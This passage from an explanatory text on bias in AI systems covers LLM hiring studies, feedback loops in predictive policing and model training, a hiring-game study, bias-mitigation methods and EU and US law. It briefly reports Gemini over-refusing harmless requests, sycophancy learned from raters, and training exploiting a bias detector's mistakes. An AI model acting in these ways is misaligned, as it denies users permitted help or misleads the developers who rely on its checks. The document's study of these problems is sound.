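At the screening stage, the average gap between men and women was close to zero, but women did worse in some male-dominated occupations and better in some female-dominated ones. Carlos Carrasco Farré, an outside expert quoted in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), compares the models to a mirror of the labour market and puts the gap in scores at about 2.7% in the most segregated occupations. In occupations where fewer than 10% of workers are women, a woman's chance of passing the first screening was 4.8 percentage points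 lower. The models also recommended 1.6% less pay for women on average, or about $79 a month on a salary of $5,000.

Pooling positions hid adverse impact at pymetrics in the same way. Gaps that run in opposite directions for different jobs may also help explain why other studies disagree. If a model prefers women as nurses and men as electricians, a researcher who tests mostly office jobs could find a different average from one who tests mostly trades. Gao and colleagues' figures are averages over entry-level postings, so they don't rule out gaps in the other direction for particular jobs.

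The experiment used finished models, so it can't show whether their stereotypes about jobs came from the original training text or from later training. The results also varied by model and by whether the applicant's gender was stated or implied by a name.

### What the mixed results suggest about rewards

Most recent chatbots don't favour white men overall, so rewards probably haven't simply passed on the prejudices of human employers. Rewards also don't seem to have penalised every kind of bias, since post-training widened the gap between older and younger applicants in most of the models that Bone and colleagues tested.

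Developers and raters may mainly look for biases they easily recognise, which would explain both results. A reply that disparages women or Black people is easy to spot, but a preference for recent graduates may look like ordinary hiring advice. Rewards that discourage disparaging replies could also affect hiring decisions that no rater saw, and they could overcorrect, as in the surgeon example.

But the evidence for this explanation is weak. Of these hiring studies, only the one by Bone and colleagues compared models before and after post-training. It found a large change in favour of Black applicants in just two models, and in both, post-training mostly removed a preference for white applicants. In the other eight, the average effect on race was close to zero, so any preference for Black applicants in those models was probably there before post-training. It might come from the text they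 learned from, which could include advice on fair hiring or the output of earlier chatbots.

The age gap may not come from rewards either. Bone and colleagues also examined intermediate versions of Olmo, an open model, and found that its bias against older applicants appeared during training on worked examples, which involves no reward. Olmo's sensitivity to qualifications also improved most at that stage. The researchers could not tell whether the same was true of the other models because they had no intermediate versions of them.

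A reward could still cause a gap of this size without anyone noticing. Suppose a model chooses the older of two equally qualified candidates half the time. Training at β = 5 would reduce this to 46.4%, a drop of 3.6 points, if the reward for choosing the older candidate were only 0.03 lower. Raters would produce that difference if they preferred the younger candidate 50.7% of the time. More than 18,000 comparisons of such candidates would be needed to distinguish this preference reliably from an even split.

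A more direct test would give a chatbot's reward model the same application under different names and graduation years, and compare the rewards for accepting and rejecting each one. None of these hiring studies did this. Until someone does, a bias in a finished chatbot is poor evidence of what its developers rewarded, because the same bias could have come from the text the chatbot first learned from, the worked examples or the reward.

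## How a system's own results create and reinforce bias

Bias can also come from a feedback loop, in which a system's own outputs shape the data it later learns from. A bank's model, for example, gets repayment records only for the people it approved.

Such a feedback loop can preserve or enlarge a bias already in the data. It can also create a bias where the data had none, because early results depend partly on luck and the system starts acting on them immediately.

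### Patrols and crime records

Predictive policing software uses records of past crimes to forecast where crime will happen, and police departments use the forecasts to decide where to patrol. HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016) explains how this can go wrong:

1. Police have patrolled some neighbourhoods more heavily than others, so a larger share of the crimes there are on record.
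2. The software learns from the records and forecasts the most crime in those neighbourhoods.
3. The department sends more patrols there.
4. The officers record more crimes there, while similar crimes elsewhere go unrecorded.
5. The new records go into the software, which makes the next forecast.

Recorded crime is a proxy target for crime, and here the system's own forecasts affect how far the two differ.

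In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) estimated how many drug users lived in each part of Oakland, California, by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two areas where most residents were non-white and poor had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas around them. Lum and Isaac then ran an algorithm published by PredPol, a large vendor of predictive policing software, on the police records for each day of 2011. The algorithm would have directed extra policing at Black people about twice as often as at white people, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups.

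The forecasts so far were biased because the records were biased, but they had not changed any records. To add a feedback loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would record 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added the extra crimes to the data used for later forecasts. The algorithm then predicted a growing share of crime in the places it had already picked.

The 20% was an assumption, and no police force acted on these forecasts. The Markup (2021) points out that the study used none of PredPol's actual predictions, and that independent reviews are rare because vendors have not released their raw data. The argument is also especially strong for drug crime, because police find much of it by looking for it. Los Angeles used PredPol to forecast property crime, which victims often report whether or not a patrol is nearby.

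### How far the loop can go

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies the loop mathematically. In the model, one officer covers two areas, and an urn contains a ball for each crime on record. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and visits the area it represents. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball for that area goes into the urn. The officer finds crime at the true rate in both areas, so any bias comes from the loop or the original records.

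Suppose crime is equally common in both areas, but past patrols have left 20 balls for A and 10 for B. The officer starts by visiting A two-thirds of the time, and so tends to find two-thirds of the new crimes there. Ensign and colleagues show that A's long-run share of the patrols is a random draw from a distribution that depends only on the starting number of balls for each area. Its average is A's starting share, here two-thirds. On average, new records therefore preserve the original bias instead of correcting it.

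Chance can also create a bias when the starting data are even. If the urn starts with one ball for each area, every long-run split is equally likely, so half the time one area ends up with more than three-quarters of the patrols.

When crime rates differ, the loop exaggerates the difference. If the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, B's share of the patrols approaches 100%, though it has only 52% of the crime. Ensign and colleagues' result describes the limit, which could take a very long time to reach. If the urn starts with 1,000 balls for each area, it will hold about 3 million before B's share reaches two-thirds. B's share might grow faster under PredPol than in the urn, because PredPol gives old crimes less weight and, instead of drawing lots, sends officers only to the places with the highest forecasts, which works like a classifier's cut-off.

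Crimes that residents report enter the records wherever the officer goes, which weakens the feedback loop. Suppose the crime rates are 10% in A and 20% in B, so that A has a third of the crime. If only the officer's discoveries count, A eventually gets no patrols. By Ensign and colleagues' formula, A gets 9% of patrols if reported crimes carry a tenth of the total weight, and 27% if they carry half. This assumes that residents of both areas report crime equally readily. Lum and Isaac doubt that they do, because trust in the police varies between neighbourhoods.

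Ensign and colleagues also show that changing the software's inputs can prevent runaway feedback and let the software learn the true crime rates. This change is needed because the number of crimes officers find depends partly on how often they look. Ten crimes in 100 visits and one crime in ten visits are evidence of the same rate, but the first adds ten balls to the urn and the second adds only one.

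According to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*, Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020 after years of criticism over racial bias and civil liberties. Santa Cruz banned predictive policing the same year, and Oakland did so in January 2021.

### Models that learn from other models

Developers train many models on text and pictures from the web, and a growing share of that material comes from earlier models. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) studied how bias changes when a model's outputs become training data for later models. They found that how much the bias grows depends closely on whether the outputs behave like random samples from the training data. Models whose outputs behaved this way were more stable in all three tests, which covered classifying images, identifying who is doing what in a picture, and generating text.

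Suppose 60% of the cooks in a collection of stories are women. If a model's stories resemble random samples from it, about 60% of their cooks will be women too, and the same will be true of a second model trained on those stories. But suppose each model favours likely words so strongly that it squares the odds of a cook being a woman. If each new model is trained on the previous one's stories, the share of women rises to 69% in the first model's stories, 84% in the second's and 96% in the third's.

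Adding new human writing limits the growth of the bias, much as reported crimes do for patrols. If half of every training set is human stories in which 60% of cooks are women, the share of cooks who are women in the whole training set levels off at 75%.

Sampling can lower accuracy, though, as it did with the blurred cooks, so a developer who wants the most accurate labels may choose the less stable system.

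Experiments with generated pictures have not found steady growth in bias. In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) replaced more and more of the photographs in two standard collections with pictures from Stable Diffusion, then trained new models, including some that write captions, on the altered collections. They expected bias to increase, but it did not do so consistently, and on some tasks it decreased. They suggest that blurry faces and other flaws in the generated pictures might be partly responsible, along with biases already in the original photographs. If the flaws did play a part, better image generators could give a different result.

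*Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations* (2024) follows image classifiers over several generations and also finds that bias can rise or fall. On simple data, such as coloured digits, a generator can match the original closely, and bias may shrink. The paper attributes the varied results to differences in the data sets, the models and the quality of the generated images. Predicting whether bias will grow therefore requires knowing how the generated data differ from the original.

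### People who absorb a system's bias

A feedback loop can also include people, who supply the labels and comparisons for later training. *How human-AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 participants, in which people who interacted with a biased AI system became more biased themselves. The increase was significantly greater than when people interacted with other people.

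AI seems to influence people partly because they expect it to be more accurate than a person. The Debrief reports that participants were less likely to be influenced when the researchers told them that the AI's judgements came from another person. This trust can help as well as harm, since interacting with an accurate AI system improved people's judgements.

If raters pick up a stereotype from a chatbot and then compare replies to train its successor, the stereotype can enter the successor's reward, as can any other stereotype that most raters share. This influence also makes human review a weaker safeguard than it seems, because a recruiter who has seen a model's biased scores is no longer an independent check on them.

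### Bias between identical groups

The urn that starts with one ball for each area can develop a bias that the data did not have. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found something similar in chatbots, using a game they adapted from psychologists' studies of how people form stereotypes.

The model plays a hiring consultant in a fictional city whose residents belong to four groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. There are 20 jobs of four types, which differ in how warm and how competent people expect the workers to be. Doctors and janitors, for example, are in different types. In each of 40 rounds, one job is open and one member of each group applies. The model picks an applicant, learns whether the hire was a success and earns a point if so. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the model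 isn't told this. It is instructed only to make as many successful hires as possible.

Wu and colleagues measured how far each group ended up in its own type of job with a stratification index:

index = 2 − average over groups of H, where H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of a group's hires that went to one type of job, and the sum covers all four types. H is 2 if a group's hires are evenly spread and 0 if they are all of one type, so the index runs from 0 for no sorting to 2 for complete sorting. The leading models averaged 1.39, which is the score if 85% of every group's hires were in one type of job and 15% in another. Random assignment scores slightly above 0 because each group gets only about ten jobs, and chance alone makes their spread uneven.

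| Who made the choices | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning before it answered | 0.89 |
| Leading models, on average | 1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Newer and larger models scored higher on the index than others in the same family. Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than eight times as high as the older Claude 3 Haiku when both answered directly. Models that did better on BBQ, a standard test of known stereotypes, tended to do worse in the hiring game. The study only covers models from 2025 or earlier, so it can't show whether the trend has continued.

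A low score on the index also doesn't by itself prove that a model treated the groups equally. A model that hired a Tufa for every job would score 0, because it would not have sorted the groups into different types of job, but it would have shut the other three groups out of work.

The models probably did not have these stereotypes before the game. When Wu and colleagues repeatedly asked the models to make a single hire, with no earlier results, the choices showed little link between groups and types of job. In the full game, the pattern also varied widely between runs. The Tufa group might mostly get jobs like doctor in one run and jobs like janitor in another.

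Wu and colleagues replaced the invented names with "White", "Black", "Hispanic" and "Asian", and used jobs that Americans associate with each group. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash still sorted the groups heavily by job, with scores from 1.21 to 1.52, but their assignments were much more consistent across runs than with the invented names. This suggests that existing stereotypes determined most of the choices. In real hiring, a stereotype could decide who gets the first chance at a job, and a 90% success rate would then usually seem to confirm the stereotype.

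*Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced* (2025) reports a related effect among interacting language models and concludes that stereotypes may emerge from the interaction itself, not only from biased training data.

### Too little exploration

Wu and colleagues attribute the sorting to too little exploration. Someone who makes repeated choices can exploit what has worked so far or explore other options to learn more about them. Exploring may give a worse result now but can lead to better choices later.

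Suppose a manager tries one member of each of four groups as a doctor. The chance that all four succeed is 0.9⁴, or 66%, leaving a 34% chance that at least one group starts with a failure. If the manager never hires from that group again, no later result can correct the bad impression. Mistaken good impressions are easier to correct, because the manager keeps hiring from the group and sees how its members do.

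Early success can also sort the groups into different jobs. If the first Tufa doctor does well, as happens 90% of the time, the model may keep choosing Tufa for similar jobs without learning anything about the other groups. Another group may get the first chance at janitorial work and keep being chosen for it for the same reason.

The stated goal gave the models no reason to avoid this. Everyone had the same chance of success, so any set of choices, from sorting the groups completely to treating them equally, would earn an average of 36 points out of 40, and the score could not reveal the bias.

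Wu and colleagues suggest that weaker models may choose more randomly, while stronger models sort more because they draw more precise conclusions from past results, in this case about differences that don't exist.

Another experiment used groups that really differed. Each group had a 90% chance of success in one type of job and a 75% to 85% chance in the others. After 40 rounds, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash named the best group for a job only 26.3% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Doubling the number of rounds did not help.

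However, even thorough exploration would have left most of the answers wrong on this test. A chooser who spread 80 hires evenly would see only five results for each group in each type of job. Naming the group with the best record, and guessing when there was a tie, would then be right only about 39% of the time, which is still better than the models did.

The models' parameters stayed the same during the game. The prompt set their goal, and the earlier hires in the conversation served as the data. A new conversation would start without those results, but a hiring agent that kept notes between sessions could carry an early impression forward for as long as it kept those notes. The experiment doesn't show whether preference training had made the models more inclined to repeat what worked.

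### Which changes reduced the sorting

Most simple changes to the models' settings and instructions had limited effects. Asking models to reason before answering usually lowered the index, but often not by a statistically significant amount. Raising the temperature made a significant difference in only one of four models, Qwen 2.5 72B, which still scored 0.91. Telling a model to be fair, describing it as valuing equality, or stating that the city valued diversity helped in some cases, but results varied between models.

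Wu and colleagues removed the points system from two other scenarios, in which models assigned refugees to cities or conscripts to military camps. The average scores were still 1.13 and 1.26, so the points system did not cause the effect.

The models relied less on the group when they had more information about the applicants, probably because they could attribute success and failure to something else. In the refugee scenario, adding age and education lowered the index by an average of 0.70, while adding hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42. The details that seemed relevant lowered it more, even though none of the details affected the outcome.

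Making success rarer also encouraged exploration. When every applicant had a 10% chance of success, Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.31 if it reasoned first, but still 1.23 if it answered directly. Employers can't make good hires rarer to improve a model's behaviour, though. When Wu and colleagues gave each job a more realistic success rate, between 6% and 87%, GPT-4o scored 0.60 with reasoning and 0.82 without.

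The most effective change was to pay for diversity. For each hire, the model earned its usual point for a success plus a bonus of

1 / (1 + number of earlier hires from the same group in the same type of job)

Suppose the model has already hired three Tufa and no Weki for jobs like doctor. Hiring another Tufa would earn an expected 0.9 points for success plus a bonus of 0.25, or 1.15. Hiring a Weki would earn 0.9 plus a bonus of 1, or 1.90. Even if the model's estimate of the Weki success rate were wrongly as low as 20%, the expected reward for hiring one would be 1.20 points, still more than for another Tufa.

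With this bonus, every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the groups less than random assignment would, and less than people who had the same bonus. These models spread the jobs more evenly because the bonus rewarded them for it, so the result doesn't show that they had become better at judging when to explore.

The bonus can also do harm if the groups really differ. When Wu and colleagues tried a version of the game in which each group was suited to one type of job, the bonus reduced the number of successful hires by discouraging correct choices. An employer who doesn't know whether such differences exist can't tell in advance how many successful hires the bonus will prevent.

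## How a reason to avoid bias can be added

The diversity bonus in the hiring game worked because it changed what earned the models points. Developers can also change the data before training, adjust a trained model's decisions, or tell the model what to avoid. These methods differ in cost, but nearly all require someone to decide first which differences count as bias.

### Changing the label or the data

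When a proxy target causes the bias, the most direct remedy is to replace the target. Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the health program's top 3%. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which a hospital that mainly wants to save money might object to. The change was possible because records of illness already existed, but an employer may have no better label to switch to.

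A developer without a better label can reweight the examples, so that some count for more in the loss than others. A common formula is

weight = (group's share of examples × label's share of examples) / share of examples with both

Suppose managers accepted 450 of 500 applicants from group A and 350 of 500 from group B:

| | Applicants | Weight | Applicants × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, accepted | 450 | 0.89 | 400 |
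| A, rejected | 50 | 2.00 | 100 |
| B, accepted | 350 | 1.14 | 400 |
| B, rejected | 150 | 0.67 | 100 |

In the weighted data, 80% of each group has the label "accepted", so knowing an applicant's group no longer helps to predict the label. If the applications are otherwise alike, the best predictor gives everyone a score of 0.8. Measured against the managers' original decisions, its loss is 0.500, compared with 0.468 for the predictor that uses the group. If the two groups were equally able, the extra loss comes only from disagreeing with the managers' prejudice, but if the managers were right about both groups, reweighting has made the model less accurate.

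Reweighting needs examples of every combination of group and decision. In the earlier example, managers accepted everyone in group A and 80% of group B. There are no rejected members of A to give more weight to, so the formula only narrows the gap from 20 points to 10.

One relabelling method trains a model on the original decisions and uses its scores to find borderline cases whose labels should change. In the table's example, the developer would change the 50 highest-scoring rejected members of B to "accepted" and the 50 lowest-scoring accepted members of A to "rejected". Managers may well have made most of their mistakes on borderline cases, but the model that identifies those cases learned from the same managers' decisions. Asking people to judge again with better information is slower but better justified. For example, telling raters that a tweet was in African American English made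 them less likely to call it offensive.

### Adjusting the decisions

Zhao and colleagues, whose classifier labelled 84% of cooks as women, left the trained model alone and changed how it chose its answers. They required the share of men among the people shown doing each activity to stay within five percentage points of the share in the training pictures. Men made up 34% of the cooks in training, so the limits for cooking are 29% and 39%. The method works like this:

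1. For each picture, the model scores every possible answer, such as "a woman cooking" or "a man cooking", by the logarithm of its probability. It picks the answer with the highest score.
2. A program counts the answers across the whole set of pictures and checks each activity against its limits.
3. If an activity is outside its limits, the program adjusts the scores in favour of the gender it has too few of. The adjustment grows by 0.1 for each person by which the count misses the limit.
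4. The model picks its answers again with the adjusted scores. The process repeats until every activity is within its limits, or 100 times at most.

Suppose the model labels 84 of 100 cooks as women and 16 as men. The lower limit is 29 men, so the count is 13 short, and the program moves the scores by 1.3 towards "man". This changes the label from woman to man in any picture where "a woman cooking" was more likely than "a man cooking", but less than exp(1.3) = 3.7 times as likely. Pictures in which the cook is clearly a woman keep their label.

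The method reduced amplification by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy:

| | Activities, before | Activities, after | Objects, before | Objects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average amplification | 0.042 | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.021 |
| Recognition score | 24.14% | 24.01% | 45.40% | 45.38% |
| Limits broken | 149 | 102 | 38 | 16 |

Many activities were still outside their limits after the adjustment. In the cooking example, the share of women fell only from 84% to 80%. The method also worked poorly for activities that had little skew in the training data. Zhao and colleagues think this is because the adjustment is the same for every picture, while some of the bias comes from what the pictures show.

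The method needs a large batch of pictures because one picture isn't enough to measure a share. It also assumes that the new pictures resemble the training pictures. If someone used it on photographs from restaurant kitchens where most cooks are men, it would push the labels towards the wrong share.

Even if the method worked perfectly, it would only bring the share of cooks labeled as women back to the 66% in the training data. A developer could aim for 50% instead, but if 66 of 100 cooks really are women, the classifier would have to mislabel at least 16 of them. An even split makes more sense for decisions such as whom to interview, where the labels may be prejudiced and the output doesn't describe anyone.

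### Penalising a behaviour in the reward

In a chatbot, a developer can subtract a penalty from the reward of every reply that shows an unwanted behaviour. Shapira and colleagues worked out the smallest penalty that stops preference training from making a behaviour more common than it was in the base model:

penalty = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀), or zero if this is negative

Here m₁ is the average of exp(β × r) over the base model's replies that show the behaviour, and m₀ is the same average over its other replies. In the earlier example, a reward advantage of 0.5 raised the share of stereotyped replies from 30% to 84%. The formula gives a penalty of 0.5, which cancels the advantage and keeps the share at 30%.

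The penalty is the smallest in the sense that, of all the models in which the behaviour has not increased, training with it gives the one closest, by KL divergence, to the model that ordinary training would have produced. It lowers the total share of stereotyped replies without changing how likely they are relative to one another. The chatbot should therefore keep most of the other things it learned from its raters about writing good replies.

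The base model's own bias also remains. A larger penalty would reduce it. In the same example, a penalty of 1 would make the reward for stereotyped replies 0.5 lower than for other replies, and training would cut their share to 3.4%. But the formula can't determine how much the bias should be reduced, because it uses the base model as its standard.

The penalty also requires a detector that identifies replies showing the behaviour. Shapira and colleagues suggest using another language model, a small classifier, or a probe that reads the chatbot's internal activity. They warn that any such detector will make mistakes and that training may exploit them. If the detector misses one stereotyped reply in ten, the missed replies make up only 3% of the base model's output, but they keep their full advantage in reward. After training at β = 5, they make up 27% of the output, and the total share of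 stereotyped replies is 48% instead of 30%.

The result also depends on what the detector counts. In the example with open insults and subtle stereotypes, a detector that flagged both would lead to a penalty of 0.38 and hold their combined share at 30%. Raters dislike the insults so much that training would nearly eliminate them anyway, so the subtle stereotypes would rise from 27% to 30% within that total.

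In principle, the penalty can also control a skew that is visible only across many replies. If the detector records whether the cook in a story is a woman, the penalty can stop the share of cooks who are women from rising. Shapira and colleagues derived the penalty for sycophancy, and they describe this part of their work as theoretical. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N.

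Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and the results might not apply to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also give a version with one penalty for all the relevant prompts. It stops the behaviour from increasing on average, but the behaviour can still increase on some prompts if it decreases on others.

### Matching the raters

Xiao and colleagues wanted to stop training from turning a 51% preference into a much larger majority. Their method, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for variety, so that training maximises

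average reward − average of ln(new probability)

The second term is larger when the model spreads its probability over many replies. The best possible model then gives each reply a probability proportional to exp(r), so the base model no longer affects the result. The odds of A against B equal the raters' odds. If 70% of raters prefer A, the chatbot gives A 70% of the time, even if the base model already favoured A.

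But the base model also keeps a chatbot's text readable. Without it, Llama-2-7B sometimes produced nonsense, including one reply that repeated the word "thank" over and over. Xiao and colleagues therefore applied preference matching to all replies except those that were very unlikely under the base model. They admit that the cutoff they chose was somewhat arbitrary.

Xiao and colleagues measured the mismatch between each trained model and its reward model by comparing how strongly the two favoured one reply over another. The mismatch fell from 2.23 to 1.57 (29%) for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 (41%) for OPT-1.3B. But the practical method did not achieve everything expected from the formula. In the Llama comparison, the average reply grew from 108 tokens to 254, and perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, rose from 4.82 to 5.64, which they treat as a loss of quality. Their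 measure of variety fell from 1.05 to 0.79, and they suggest that the line they drew may have concentrated the model on fewer replies.

Matching the raters' preferences also preserves their prejudices. If 70% of raters prefer stories in which the surgeon is a man, a perfectly matched chatbot will make 70% of its surgeons men. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that raters may be biased, and recommend collecting better data. Preference matching helps prevent amplification, but someone who objects to the raters' preferences needs another method as well.

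The three methods by Zhao, Shapira, Xiao and their colleagues each hold a model to an existing standard, whether the training data, the base model or the raters. This makes them easier to justify, because developers don't have to choose the right share themselves. It also means that none of them can remove a bias that the standard contains.

Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF*, try to reduce several biases at once without naming any of them. For each comparison in the training data, they take the gap in reward between the winning and losing reply. They then add a term to the reward model's loss that favours similar gaps across all the comparisons. One measure of similarity is

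(sum of the gaps)² / (number of gaps × sum of the squared gaps)

Gaps of 2 and 2 score 1, and gaps of 3 and 1 score 0.8. The new reward models gave more similar rewards to helpfulness and harmlessness data, and predicted raters' choices about as accurately as an ordinary reward model.

Distributing rewards more evenly probably doesn't always reduce prejudice. Suppose raters strongly prefer true replies to false ones, with a gap of 3, and slightly prefer male surgeons to female ones, with a gap of 0.1. Making these gaps more similar would give the prejudice more weight relative to the truth. Ouyang and colleagues make clear that they use "fairness" to mean an even distribution of rewards, which is different from the absence of social bias.

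### Written principles

Developers can also replace some of the raters' judgements with written rules. Anthropic described one such method, called constitutional AI, in December 2022. A language model writes a reply, criticizes it using a principle from a list, and then revises it. The developers train the model on the revised replies. Next, a model compares pairs of new replies according to the principles, and the developers train the reward model on its choices. The original principles included instructions to avoid racist and sexist replies.

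Adding written principles to training gives the system a reason to avoid bias even when a hurried rater would miss it. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for such methods, because they attribute sycophancy to raters' preferences rather than to a fault in how the reward model learns. The principles are also easier to inspect and dispute than the habits of thousands of raters.

But the model that applies the principles was itself trained on human text, so it may overlook the same prejudices that people do. A rule against racist replies also does little to prevent a skew that appears only across many replies, or covert bias based on dialect. Anthropic's original method still used human comparisons to judge helpfulness, so those comparisons could bring prejudice into the reward.

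### Asking a model to avoid bias

The easiest remedy is to ask the model to avoid bias. Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, tested this on chatbots of eight sizes, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. They asked each question on its own, with a request for an unbiased answer, and with the same request plus a chance to reason about how to avoid bias. They never defined bias for the models or told them how the answers would be scored.

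One test used BBQ, the collection of questions about known stereotypes. In one question, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a cab with a phone, and the model must say who was uncomfortable using it. The question doesn't include that information, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. Without the request to avoid bias, larger models relied more on stereotypes. With the request and the reasoning, the largest model's bias score fell by 84%. The request began to reduce bias at about 22 billion parameters, and more RLHF reduced bias with every version of the prompt.

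In another test, models filled in a pronoun for a worker such as a nurse. Ganguli and colleagues calculated the correlation between how often a model wrote "her" for an occupation and the share of women in that occupation in US statistics. The correlation was about 0.5 without instructions, close to 0 when they asked for an unbiased answer, and close to 1 when they asked the model to match the statistics. The model could follow either standard, and the researchers said it was unclear which was better.

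Later work disagrees about what these results mean. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) disputes the threshold of 22 billion parameters. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) found that models were not sensitive to moral differences and could not make good use of outside feedback when correcting themselves. These findings are compatible with the 84% reduction, because a model may follow a request to avoid stereotypes when a question obviously invites one, but fail to recognise a prejudiced reply when nobody has pointed out the problem.

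In the hiring game, where the groups were invented and no known stereotype applied, telling models to be fair helped only sometimes. An instruction also works only while it is in the prompt, whereas training with a different reward changes the model.

### Corrections that miss or overshoot

Someone has to choose which bias to measure, and a system can improve by that measure while getting worse by another. When the predicted outcome is more common in some groups than in others, no imperfect system can satisfy every standard of fairness. A developer can also overlook a group, as Amsterdam did when its reweighting helped migrants but widened a gap involving full-time parents. Checking more groups helps, but the number of groups grows quickly as characteristics are combined. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 combinations, and some of these will contain too few people for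 a reliable test.

Corrections can also go too far. In a third experiment, Ganguli and colleagues asked models whether a student should get a place on a law school course, and changed only the student's race. With no instructions, the largest model was three percentage points less likely to admit Black students than white ones. When they asked it to ignore race and let it reason first, it was seven points more likely to admit Black students. The gap closed at about 200 steps of RLHF, then reversed as training continued. When they asked the model to ignore race but didn't let it reason first, the gap closed at about 600 steps.

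Ganguli and colleagues note that favouring Black students might be desirable when a decision is meant to make up for past injustice and the law allows it. But they had told the model not to consider race, so it did not follow their instruction. A developer who stopped training at 200 steps would have found no gap. Whether the model corrected by the right amount depended on how long it was trained and how the researchers worded the question, so a setting that works in one test may be wrong in use.

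Google's chatbot Gemini is the best-known example of overshooting. In February 2024, users who asked it for pictures of German soldiers from 1943 or of America's founding fathers got images that included Black and Asian people. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people while it worked on the problem. Google said it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to allow for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. It also said the system had become too cautious and had refused some harmless requests.

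The original aim was reasonable. Image generators had been showing far fewer female engineers than their training data contained, and someone who asks for a picture of an engineer usually does not specify a sex or race. The prompt about 1943 specifies a historical setting, which makes some pictures much more accurate than others. A correction that treats both prompts the same way must fail on one. A better correction would depend on what the user asked for, but it would be harder to build and test.

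### When groups really differ

Treating every group alike can produce wrong answers. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, give the example of the US military draft, which by law applies only to men. A chatbot that says it applies equally to men and women is wrong. Wang and colleagues also argue that the same insult can harm some groups more than others. Calling a Muslim person a terrorist may be worse than calling a girl one, because it draws on a stereotype.

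They tested ten models on 16,000 questions from eight scenarios, and separated questions of fact, such as the one about the draft, from questions of value, such as the one about the insult. Recognising relevant differences was a separate dimension of fairness, so a model could do well on other fairness tests and badly on this one. Existing methods of reducing bias could make models worse at recognising these differences, as one would expect if those methods teach a model to give the same answer whichever group a question mentions.

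*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) offers another explanation for the mistakes. It suggests that models can often recognise the differences, but fall back on the simpler rule of treating everyone equally when they must also decide what the differences imply. It proposes asking the model which differences between the groups are relevant before asking for a decision. Across four sets of questions and ten models, this worked significantly better than asking for the decision straight away. If the explanation is right, some apparent damage from bias training may be easy to repair with a better prompt.

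There are good reasons to keep true differences between groups in a model's answers. People use chatbots to learn about law and health, and leaving out race made a model's estimates of diabetes risk less accurate for both white and Asian patients. A chatbot that leaves out differences in pay or illness also makes injustice harder to notice.

A model can treat a stereotype as a fact, or count a fact about a group against an individual. Most nurses are women, and a chatbot should say so if someone asks. But that is no reason for a model that has a male nurse's qualifications to give his application a lower score. A single rule about whether to consider sex will not work for both cases, because sex is relevant only to the general question about nurses.

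### What the law requires

The main duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in employment, education, credit and law enforcement. Developers of these systems must examine their data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and correct them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10*, they must also state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure, so a developer who used cost of care as a measure of illness would have to say so.

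Article 15 of the Act, also reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Developers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. A predictive policing system that learned from patrols it had directed would be an obvious candidate for this rule.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start for most high-risk uses on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect that July moved the date to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The delay was partly due to late technical standards. Only one, on quality management, had appeared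 by October 2026. The Act doesn't specify which measure of bias to use or how large a gap is acceptable, so developers still have little guidance on the hardest choice.

The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also lets more organisations use sensitive personal data to find and correct bias. Developers can't check for bias between ethnic groups without knowing people's ethnicity, but European data protection law tightly restricts the use of such information. The original Act made an exception for developers of high-risk systems. The amendment extends it to organisations that use those systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems, though it doesn't require these organisations to look for bias. They may use sensitive data only if other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also keep it secure, not pass it on,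 and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

Since 1991, the US Civil Rights Act has explicitly provided that an employer may be liable for a practice that disproportionately harms people of a particular race or sex, even unintentionally, unless the practice is job-related and necessary. An executive order in April 2025 turned federal agencies away from such cases, but it can't repeal the statute, so applicants can still sue.

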